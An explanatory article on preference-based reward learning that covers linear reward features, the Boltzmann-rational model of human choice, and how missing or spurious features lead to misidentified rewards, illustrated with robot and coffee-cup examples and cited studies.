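# Linear reward features and Boltzmann-rational humans in preference-based reward learning

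## Learning a reward from human choices

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants a machine to do from what that person does or chooses. For example, the person might guide a robot arm across a table, or read two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. A learning program uses records like these to infer a reward function, which gives each outcome or behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. The machine then looks for behaviour with a high number.

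The obvious alternative to learning a reward function is to write it by hand. This works for board games, where winning is easy to define, but most tasks are harder to define an objective for. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that people expert in both machine learning and walking struggled to define an objective that would get a machine to walk on two legs.

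To infer a reward from recorded choices, researchers must first assume what form the reward takes and how a person with a given reward would choose. They usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measured properties of the behaviour, and that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Under this rule, people choose better options more often, but not always.

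### The two assumptions as formulas

A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions. For a robot arm, it describes where every joint is and what every motor does from the start of a movement to its end. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as its length, and φ(ξ) is the list of all the features the designer chose to measure. A person can show what they want through a demonstration, by performing the behaviour themselves, or through a comparison, by stating which of two trajectories they prefer. With a language model, whole responses take the place of trajectories.

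The linear reward assumption is then

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ).

The designer supplies the features, and the program learns only the weights w, one per feature. Having so few values to learn is a large part of the appeal when every data point takes a person's time. However, no feature can change how much another one matters unless the designer adds their interaction as a feature.

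The rule linking a person's reward to what they choose is the human model. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality. Offered a set of options C, the person chooses ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every option ξ′ in C. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β goes to infinity they never err. With only two options the formula reduces to

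P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(B) − r(A)))),

a logistic curve in the difference between the two rewards. This two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model.

The exponential form can be derived in several ways, including from maximum entropy. The simpler, everyday reason for using it is that people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equally good, and the formula has that property. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that this property probably explains the formula's empirical success and widespread use, though they acknowledge that the formula misses other aspects of how people decide.

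### A robot, a cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk. The designer measures two features, the length of the path and whether it passes over a laptop (1 if it does, 0 if not). The person's true weights are −1 for length and −2 for the laptop. Two paths are available at first.

| Path | Length | Passes laptop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −3 |
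| C | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The person values B, the detour, one unit of reward more than A, which moves the cup over the laptop. At β = 1, they choose B with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. At β = 3, they choose more reliably, picking B with probability 0.95, but still choose A about one time in twenty.

If the person instead demonstrates a path, with all three paths available, the denominator has three terms. At β = 1, the probability of demonstrating B is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴), or 0.58. A real arm has too many possible paths to compute the denominator exactly, so much of the technical work on learning from demonstrations has gone into approximating it.

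### Many kinds of behaviour, one formula

The same formula can cover behaviour that doesn't look like choosing. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating many kinds of human feedback, though not all, as approximately rational choices from a set. Their method requires the set of options the person was choosing from and a grounding function that turns each option into a robot trajectory, since a reward is defined only for trajectories.

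In a comparison, the person chooses between the two trajectories shown, so the choice set is explicit and each option is already a trajectory. In a demonstration, the options are also trajectories, but the choice set is implicit and consists of every trajectory the person could have demonstrated.

Corrections take more work because a push has no reward of its own. If the robot is carrying the cup along path A and the person pushes its arm away from the laptop, the options are all the pushes they could have given at that moment. The grounding function turns each push into a path by smoothly bending the robot's planned path through the point where the push would put the arm, keeping the same start and finish. The program can then compare the path from the actual push with the paths from the others. Jeon and colleagues treat the off switch similarly. Someone who hits it could have done nothing,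 so they have in effect chosen for the robot to stop and stay still over whatever it was about to do.

Once different kinds of feedback have the same form, the program can combine them by multiplying the probabilities of the person's choices, provided the choices are independent given the person's reward. If some kinds of feedback are noisier than others, the program uses a separate β for each kind.

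Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the implicit set is the weak point, because nobody observes it and the designer may get it wrong. Suppose the robot assumes that a path of length 2 avoiding the laptop was open, when a glass was blocking it. A demonstration of B then looks like a preference for a longer path over a shorter one that was just as safe, so the robot assigns a lower probability to the person minding length at all.

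### From choices back to weights

The formulas so far give the probability of each choice when the weights are known. Learning infers the weights from observed choices, most directly with Bayes' rule. The learner multiplies the prior probability of each candidate w by the probability that a person with those weights would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they add to one.

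Suppose the robot considers two candidate sets of reward weights for the person with the cup. The careful candidate, (−1, −2), is the true one. The hurried candidate, (−1, −0.5), gives the laptop little weight. Its rewards are −2.5 for A and −3 for B, so at β = 1 a person with these weights would choose B with probability 0.38, compared with 0.73 for the careful candidate. The robot starts by assigning each candidate a probability of 50%. If the person picks B, the probability of the careful candidate rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38), or 0.66. Two more choices of B would raise it to 0.88.

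These figures depend on the assumed β. If it overstates how reliably people choose, their mistakes have too much influence. At β = 3, the first choice of B alone raises the careful candidate's probability to 0.84, but if the person picks A by mistake, the probability falls to 0.05, compared with 0.30 at β = 1.

When the weights are continuous, the updated belief usually has no closed form, so programs work with random samples from it. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) start from a belief based on demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons. Their formula for the starting belief is an approximation because it omits the denominator, which varies with w. A comparison yields at most one bit of information, so they choose each question for the information they expect from the answer. They prove that when the program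 chooses questions this way, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last.

Maximum likelihood takes less computation and looks for the single w that makes the observed choices most probable. For comparisons with a linear reward, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between feature lists, and any local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum. Neural-network rewards use the same objective, but without that guarantee. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes the usual practice in preference-based reinforcement learning as minimising binary cross-entropy under the Bradley–Terry model, which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the labels.

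Suppose the person compares A and B a hundred times and picks B 73 times. At β = 1, the best-fitting reward difference is ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. This determines only that the length weight minus the laptop weight is 1, so the weights could be (−1, −2) or (−3, −4). Comparing B with C determines the individual weights, because those paths differ only in length. If the person also picks B over C 73% of the time, the length weight must be −1 and the laptop weight −2.

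Comparisons can't separate β from w, however many are collected. The two enter the formula only as a product, so a reliable person with mild preferences can produce the same choice probabilities as an unreliable person with strong ones. Researchers handle this by fixing β, often at 1, or by capping the size of w. The ambiguity doesn't affect how paths are ranked, because doubling every weight leaves their order unchanged.

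A person's mistakes help the robot learn how strongly they prefer one option to another. A person who never errs would pick B all hundred times, and the robot would learn only that the laptop weight is the more negative of the two, not by how much. Barnett and colleagues built a method on this observation. They simulated 21 teachers with β spread between 0 and 4, all comparing restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options, and had a program choose which teacher to ask. Choosing the teacher whose answer was expected to most improve the program's belief about the reward worked better than always asking the most reliable one. The program began with reliable teachers, whose answers show which option is better, and gradually moved to noisier ones, whose errors show by how much.

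Barnett and colleagues also prove that the belief converges on the true weights when teachers with known, positive and finite β answer unlimited random questions. The proof assumes that the teachers follow the Boltzmann rule and that their reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.

### Where the assumptions are in use

Robotics papers often assume both a linear reward and a Boltzmann-rational human. Bıyık and colleagues did so in 2020, as do Merker, Walker and Bobu in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). In one of that paper's test scenes, a simulated arm carries a coffee cup past a laptop, and the features include the distance to the laptop and how upright the cup stays. The simulated demonstrator has a separate β for each feature, to represent what the person is paying attention to. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also uses a linear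 reward, within the reward-rational choice framework. Its demonstrators choose one action at a time, judging each by the total reward they expect to follow from it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its responses. The logistic choice rule is the same as in robotics, and Freedman and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality the dominant model for safety finetuning of large language models. The reward differs from the robotics case because it comes from a large neural network. Typically the network's last step is a weighted sum of its internal activations, known as an embedding, so the reward is linear in the embedding. But the network learns these features from data rather than having people pick them by hand, and it is hard to say what they measure. Theorists often treat the embedding as fixed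 and given, which makes the reward linear in known features again. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) does this, and describes linear rewards as standard in preference-based RLHF and a tractable baseline.

Researchers who relied on these simplifications have been fairly open about them. Bıyık's doctoral thesis on learning from comparisons, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), ends with a list of limitations for future work to address. Its use of Bayesian learning restricted parametric rewards to functions with few parameters. Experts had to design the features by hand and could get them wrong. Every model of how people answer assumed that their most likely answer is the one their true reward favours, although Bıyık's own earlier work had found people making consistently suboptimal choices under risk, even with only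 two options. The list doesn't include linearity itself, and the thesis also tries Gaussian processes, which are more flexible but become hard to fit as the number of features grows.

Barnett and colleagues drew up a similar list a year later. They had assumed that each teacher's β is known and constant, and they noted that Boltzmann models don't account for systematic biases in human judgement. They also left nonlinear rewards and teachers who want different things to future work. Freedman and colleagues, a team with three of the same four authors, soon showed how to estimate β from people's answers. But *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed β, representing the overall noisiness of the feedback, as the standard approach.

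## What a reward linear in features can express

A linear reward, w · φ(ξ), applies the same weights to every trajectory. Raising feature i by one unit therefore changes the reward by wᵢ, regardless of the current values of feature i and the other features. The features can be any functions of the trajectory, including nonlinear ones.

Along with linearity, papers often assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps (additivity over time) and that the listed features cover everything the person cares about (completeness).

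These assumptions can hold or fail separately. The reward for carrying the coffee cup is linear, but it isn't additive over time, because the laptop feature is 1 whether the cup crosses the laptop once or five times. Merker and colleagues assume both properties, giving each state a reward w · φ(s) and summing over the states. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) also sums over steps but represents each step's reward with a neural network, so the total is additive but need not be linear. Any of these rewards would be incomplete if the person also cared about keeping the cup upright and no feature measured its tilt.

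### Why researchers adopted the linear form

Ng and Russell used linear rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early paper on inferring a reward from observed behaviour. They could give each state its own reward when the set of states was finite. This is impossible with infinitely many states, so they approximated the reward by a weighted sum of features, whose weights they could find efficiently by linear programming.

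Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed what else linearity offers. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it earns on average. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π).

The weights come outside the average because they are the same at every step. The remaining term, μ(π), lists the policy's expected feature totals, known as its feature expectations. The weights also come outside the average when the features describe whole trajectories. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between path A and path B, the expected path length is 2.5 and the expected laptop feature is 0.5. With weights of −1 and −2, the value is −3.5, halfway between the rewards of the two paths.

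A robot can therefore do as well as an expert without knowing the weights w. If its feature expectations match the expert's, the two policies have equal value under every w. If the feature expectations are within distance ε of each other and w has length at most 1, the values differ by at most ε.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. At each step, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the expert. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never find the expert's actual reward.

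They also proved that, for k features, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states in this formula. One test grid had 16,384 cells but only 64 features, one for each block of 256 cells. Still, for 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations to get within a tenth of the largest possible value with 95% confidence.

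Linearity also prevents a fit to comparisons from getting stuck at a local maximum below the global one. If a person picks B over A, the log-likelihood of that answer is −log(1 + exp(−β w · Δ)), where Δ = φ(B) − φ(A). This is concave in w · Δ, which is linear in w, so it is also concave in w. Summing over comparisons preserves concavity, and every local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum.

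If the person never errs, picking B over A implies w · Δ ≥ 0, which confines the weights to one side of a flat boundary. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose each question so that its boundary cuts through the middle of the region of weights still possible. With n features, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore adds a number of questions proportional to n. However, a single mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true weights.

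Shi and Knox also value linear rewards because they are easy to interpret. If the weights are −1 for length and −2 for the laptop, a designer can see that the robot will accept up to two extra units of length to avoid the laptop.

### A lid that should be on and off

Suppose the coffee cup has a lid. The person wants the lid on while the robot moves the cup and off while the robot pours. The designer supplies two yes/no features, L for whether the lid is on and M for whether the cup is moving, so the reward is w_L L + w_M M.

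| Context | Reward, lid on | Reward, lid off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | w_L + w_M | w_M | w_L |
| Pouring | w_L | 0 | w_L |

To match what the person wants, the difference must be positive while moving and negative while pouring. But the difference is w_L in both rows, so a linear reward in these features favours the lid either in both contexts or in neither, and no weights can represent the person's preference.

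A learning program will still return a weight for the lid. Suppose the person values the right lid position one unit above the wrong one and chooses with β = 1, so they pick the right position 73% of the time. If 80% of the comparisons are about moving and 20% about pouring, they choose "lid on" in 64% of all comparisons. The best-fitting w_L is ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.57, so the robot will leave the lid on while it pours. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions only reduces the uncertainty about this weight. With an even split between the two contexts, the best fit is zero, as if the person didn't care about the lid.

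The designer can fix this by adding the product L × M as a third feature. The reward −L + 2LM gives the lid +1 while moving and −1 while pouring, and it is still linear in its three features. But the designer has to know that these two features interact, or else include every product. Ten yes/no features have 45 pairwise products. Including products of three or more features brings the total to 1,023 weights, enough to give each combination of feature values its own reward.

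### Thresholds, saturation and strict priorities

Some preferences involve only one feature and still aren't linear in it. Suppose the person wants the cup at least 30 cm from the laptop and doesn't care how much farther away it is. With distance as the feature, moving from 30 to 50 cm adds as much reward as moving from 10 to 30 cm, so the robot may take a long detour to gain distance that doesn't matter to the person. Replacing distance with the smaller of distance and 30 cm solves the problem, but the program can't adjust the 30 because it is part of the feature. A designer who doesn't know the threshold can supply several such features with different cut-offs and let the program weight them.

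Saturation is more gradual, with each extra unit worth less than the one before. Suppose a robot can make four trips to bring drinks to a meeting, and the person would rather have two coffees and two waters than four of either. If the reward is linear in the number of each drink, the mixed order is worth the average of the other two, so it can never be strictly the best of the three. A Boltzmann-rational person would then choose it at most a third of the time, whatever the weights and β. Using the square root of each count as a feature would work. With both weights equal to 1, the mixed order scores 2.83 and the other two score 2.

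A person may have a strict priority, such as never wanting the cup to pass over the laptop, however much that would shorten the path. But a linear reward always sets an exchange rate between features. With weights of −1 on length and −2 on laptop crossings, avoiding one crossing is worth two extra units of length. If path lengths never differ by more than 10 units, a laptop weight of −11 ranks the paths correctly. With that weight, however, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would choose the laptop path over an equally long safe one only about once in 60,000 times, so after seeing one such mistake, the program would probably infer a much smaller weight. The large weight also fails to enforce the priority if crossings happen by chance, because a 1% risk of a crossing lowers expected reward by only 0.11, and the robot will accept that risk to shorten the path by 0.2 units.

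### Rewards that do not add up over time

The peak-end rule is a hypothesis in psychology, associated with Daniel Kahneman, that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and very little by how long it lasted.

Suppose a passenger compares two rides in a self-driving car. The first lasts two minutes, with discomfort levels of 2 and 8. The second starts the same way but adds a third minute at level 4. The total discomfort is 10 on the first ride and 14 on the second. If the passenger judges each ride by the average of its peak and final discomfort, the first scores 8 and the second 6, so they prefer the longer ride. An additive reward can reproduce this preference only by giving a minute at level 4 a positive reward, which gives the car an incentive to prolong mild discomfort.

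The passenger's reward is still linear, because it is a weighted sum of two trajectory features, peak discomfort and final discomfort, but it is not additive over time. Standard planning methods rely on additivity, which lets them choose the next action from the current state without keeping track of the rewards already collected. A designer can restore additivity by adding the worst discomfort so far to the state and giving the whole reward at the last step, but this makes the planning problem larger. Bobu and colleagues treat the sum over time as an approximation to the person's reward, and cite classical utility theory to support this.

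### Richer features

All these repairs suggest a general defence of linearity, that any reward is linear if the features are rich enough. This is trivially true, because the designer could use the reward itself as the only feature. With finitely many states, a yes/no feature for each state also makes every reward that depends only on the state linear. Shi and Knox attribute a version of this defence to Ng and Russell, who argued that any nonlinearity can go into the features.

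The designer has the harder job of choosing the features. One feature per state would require 16,384 weights in Abbeel and Ng's grid, and learning the reward for one cell would not help predict the reward for its neighbour. A useful feature set has to be small but still contain the right thresholds and interactions, so the designer has to know a good deal about the person's preferences before learning starts.

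Bobu and colleagues point out that the choice of features limits every class of reward, however flexible. A finite list leaves out infinitely many possible features, and a neural network that takes the list as input can't recover information the list lacks. If no feature measures the cup's tilt, the network can't learn that the person wants the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues address this by having people teach the robot new features. Linearity is a separate limitation, since a network given only L and M could learn the lid preference, but a reward linear in L and M could not express it.

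Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that are only nearly linear. If the true reward of each state differs from a weighted sum of the features by some error, their algorithm's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error. This bound guarantees little in the lid example because the error is large. The closest linear reward, even with a constant added, gives the lid a weight of zero and is wrong by 0.5 in all four combinations of lid and context, when the whole preference is worth only 1.

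### When only the zero reward fits

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) studied how the same conflict affects learning from demonstrations. They used linear Markov decision processes, task models in which both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in known features of each state and action. An action's long-run value, meaning its immediate reward plus the best that can follow, is then linear in those features too.

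A reward of zero everywhere makes any expert's behaviour optimal, since no behaviour can beat any other under it. Many other rewards also make a deterministic expert's behaviour optimal, but if the reward is restricted to particular features, the zero reward may be the only one that does.

Their smallest example has two states, two actions and one feature, and the same structure as the lid problem. Let the feature be 1 if the lid is on. While moving, the expert puts the lid on, which is optimal only if w ≥ 0. While pouring, the expert takes it off, which is optimal only if w ≤ 0. So w must be 0, and the inferred reward is zero everywhere even though the expert has a clear preference in both states. If the feature had instead been 1 whenever the lid was in the right position, any positive weight would have explained the behaviour.

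Lazzati and colleagues state the general result using a separating hyperplane, a flat boundary with one set of points on each side. For each time step, they put the features of the expert's actions in one set and those of the rejected actions in another. They conclude that if no hyperplane separates the two sets at any time step, only the zero reward is compatible with the behaviour.

This condition needs a correction, because it pools actions from different states, while optimality compares only the actions available in the same state. Suppose the expert's action has a feature value of 0.6 in one state, against 0.5 for the alternative, and 0.2 in another state, against 0.1. No cut-off separates {0.6, 0.2} from {0.5, 0.1}, yet any positive weight makes the expert's action best in both states. The zero reward is forced if, at every time step, w = 0 is the only vector of value weights that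 satisfies

w · (φ(s, expert's action) − φ(s, rejected action)) ≥ 0

for every state the expert visits and every action they reject there. The lid example with one feature meets this stricter condition. If the designer adds M as a second feature, its weight can take any value, because putting the lid on or off doesn't change whether the cup is moving. The reward need not be zero any more, but it still contains nothing about the lid.

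The set of compatible rewards is also unstable. Lazzati and colleagues note that changing the expert's action in a single state can shrink the set from a continuum to the zero reward alone, or do the reverse. If the person had left the lid on while pouring, every positive weight would have fitted. Because of this instability, the number of expert samples needed to estimate the whole set grows with the number of states, even in a linear Markov decision process. Abbeel and Ng avoided this growth because they only wanted to match the expert's performance.

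Programs can reduce the problem by not requiring the expert to be exactly optimal. Lazzati and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing test with a measure of how compatible each reward is with the demonstrations, and the number of samples their algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of states. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), Ng and Russell's method for continuous states used a soft penalty in case no linear reward made the expert optimal. Boltzmann rationality also allows for contradictory choices, but it doesn't add the missing interaction, so evenly split lid comparisons still produce a weight of zero.

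### Linear rewards in 2026

Researchers still use linear rewards, often so that a program can choose which questions to ask. *CRED* (2026) assumes a reward linear in trajectory features and picks the comparisons expected to give the most information about the weights. It also varies the environment, which earlier methods kept fixed.

Merker and colleagues also rely on each feature having its own weight. Their program sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught weights, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and pulls the irrelevant ones towards zero. It then asks mostly about the poorly taught features. In simulation, this beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when the program could ask only a few questions. The robot can also ask the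 person to attend only to certain features, and the program then drops the others from its model of the person's answer. Dropping them is simple because each feature contributes a separate term to the reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) say in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* that they assume linearity so that their program can choose informative comparisons. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, agree on a small set of features. The program then generates trajectories by drawing random feature totals, without running anything in the environment, and learns the feature weights from preferences between these trajectories.

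One test involved giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, with preferences supplied by a language model working from a written description of the goals. The learned reward's ranking of trajectories had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. When the preferences were generated from the true reward, the method also needed substantially fewer of them than a neural-network reward trained on real trajectories. The features seem to explain much of the method's performance, because it did substantially worse when it drew its imagined trajectories from the raw observations. No human supplied any of the preferences, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible.

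In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward looks for the smallest set of examples that will convey it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses the fact that, with a linear reward and a perfectly reliable teacher, every piece of feedback reduces to one or more constraints of the form w · Δ ≥ 0. Choosing what to teach then becomes a set-cover problem, in which the teacher looks for the fewest environments, and then the fewest pieces of feedback, that together produce all the available constraints. In a 6 × 6 grid world, a greedy version of this method taught rewards that led to optimal behaviour on layouts the learner had never seen. The paper also proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment may not be enough. For example, if a desk has no laptop, no two paths over it differ in the laptop feature, so no comparison can reveal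 that feature's weight.

Methods that assume a linear reward gain efficiency by restricting what they can learn, but this restriction can keep their error from falling below a certain level. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process, which can fit curved relationships, in a simulated human–robot system. With more queries, the Gaussian process kept improving, but the linear model's error in predicting preferences levelled off above 10%.

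## Missing and misleading features

The repairs in the last section assume that the feature list covers what the person cares about, even if clumsily. When it doesn't, most learning programs can't detect the problem.

Suppose the person with the coffee cup doesn't care whether it passes over the laptop but wants it kept level, and path A tilts it. The robot has no feature for tilt and is still deciding between its two candidates, careful (−1, −2) and hurried (−1, −0.5). Both are wrong because the true laptop weight is zero. Each time the person picks B over A, the odds in favour of the careful candidate grow by a factor of about 1.94. After ten choices, the probability the robot assigns to that candidate has risen from 50% to 99.9%. On another desk, where the level path crosses the laptop, the robot will tilt the cup to avoid the laptop.

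Bayes' rule can't prevent this, because it rescales the candidates' probabilities to add to one whether or not the true reward is among them. A spread-out belief represents uncertainty about which candidate is right, assuming that one of them is. As data accumulate, the belief concentrates on the candidate that makes the observed choices most probable, even if that candidate explains them badly. Researchers call the set of candidate rewards the hypothesis space, and they call it misspecified if it doesn't contain the true reward.

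### Using β to notice a missing feature

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a way for a robot to notice this problem. If the person's behaviour looks improbable under every candidate, the features probably leave out whatever the person cares about. Instead of fixing β in advance, their program infers it together with the weights:

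b′(w, β) ∝ P(input | w, β) × b(w, β),

where b is the belief before the input and b′ the belief after it. The program restricts w to length 1, which makes values of β comparable across candidates.

If some w explains the input well, the robot's belief moves towards that w and a high β. If none does, it moves towards β near zero. At β = 0, every w gives the input the same probability, so the input doesn't change the robot's belief about the weights. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's "situational confidence". A robot with low confidence can ignore the input, or stop and ask the person what they meant.

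They first tested the method on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for movement speed, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's closeness to the laptop. It considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and used 1,500 sampled paths to approximate the Boltzmann denominator.

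When participants were told to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the correct weights. The twelve combined also favored those weights, but two people had passed too close to the laptop, so the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration. Participants then had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors at the lowest values of β, as the researchers had hoped.

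Two other cases went less well. From a different starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but one demonstration left it unsure of the weights, and it needed all twelve to find the right ones. The feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. β can therefore be high when a feature is missing and low when it isn't.

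Corrections need a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues estimated β from how efficiently a push changed the features. If u is the person's push and u* is the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature values, the estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from the table. Pushing the arm straight down is close to the gentlest way to lower it, so β̂ is large. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower the arm by accident, but most of their effort did nothing to the robot's one feature, so β̂ is small.

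To calibrate the estimate β̂, the researchers told each of twelve more people which feature to correct and recorded single pushes from them. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's feature set included that feature. The robot could then use each β̂ to compute the probability that its features explained the push, and make a smaller update when this probability was low.

In a user study, another twelve participants corrected the arm under both the new method and one with a fixed β. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it had no feature for the error. In those tasks, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one on the measured features. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but no significant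 difference in whether the robot did the task the way they wanted. This is about what one would expect, since the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing from a push but can't teach it to hold the cup upright without a feature for the cup's angle.

Bobu and colleagues tested only simple movements with a few features. They expect detection to be harder with more flexible rewards, because some reward will fit almost any single input. They also acknowledge that a low β doesn't show whether the features or the Boltzmann model of the person is wrong.

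### A consistent person who looks random

A missing feature can make a reliable person look almost completely unreliable. Suppose a person with β = 3 compares pairs of options, and in each pair one option is better by 1 on the features the robot can see. A hidden feature adds 2 to that option's advantage in half of the pairs and subtracts 2 in the other half, so the true difference is either 3 or −1.

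In the first half of the pairs, the person picks the visibly better option with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁹), or 0.9999. In the other half, the probability is 1 / (1 + e³), or 0.047. The average is 0.5237. Although the person chooses the option they truly prefer about 98% of the time, a robot whose model omits the hidden feature will infer a β of ln(0.5237/0.4763), which is about 0.09, or roughly a thirtieth of the true value.

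More comparisons of the same kind only make the robot more certain that β is 0.09. Other kinds of questions can distinguish this person from someone who really does choose almost at random.

| Test | Reliable person, hidden feature | Person with β = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question twice: answers agree | 95% | 50% |
| Raise the visible difference to 2: visibly better option chosen | 75% | 55% |
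| Raise the visible difference to 3: visibly better option chosen | 98% | 57% |
| Keep the visible difference at 1 and the hidden feature equal: visibly better option chosen | 95% | 52% |

Repeating questions is the easiest test to run, although people may remember their first answer. The robot can't run the last test exactly, because the hidden feature is unknown, but it can approximate it by showing two options that are identical except for one small, visible change.

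Even a clear result would show only that the person responds consistently to something outside the model. That could be a missing feature, a missing interaction like the one between the lid and the movement of the cup, or a bias such as always favouring the option on the left. In general, choices alone can't separate values from biases, so the robot would need further assumptions or another source of information.

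The hidden feature is harder to notice when it is correlated with a visible one. If the hidden feature favours the visibly better option in 90% of the pairs instead of half, the person picks that option 90% of the time and the robot infers a β of 2.25. The person then looks fairly reliable, with a simple preference. The robot attributes the hidden feature's influence to the visible one, as it did when people kept the cup away from both their bodies and the laptop.

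### Features that happen to predict the answers

Extra features can mislead a learning program too. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward based only on colour therefore fits the person's answers as well as one based only on size, and so does any mixture of the two. If the program weights the features equally, it will score a large blue box and a small red one the same, and if it relies on colour alone, it will choose the small red one.

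In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem, known as causal confusion, in simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers generated trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, and used the true reward to label which trajectory in each pair was better. They trained a neural-network reward on 52,326 of these error-free comparisons, then trained a robot on the learned reward.

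The network's inputs included everything needed to compute the true reward, plus some irrelevant features. In Reacher, the true reward depends on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort used, but the network also received the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
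|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the poor behaviour than for the behaviour trained on the true reward, so the robot's training wasn't to blame. The Reacher arm folded up and spun, which earned a learned reward of 45, compared with 3 for reaching properly. High joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the spinning arm reached speeds far beyond any in those data. The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training ones, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

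When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features from Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant feature. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. On that side, the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions shrinks along with the distance between them, and the network learned to reward a lower signed difference. The robot therefore carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

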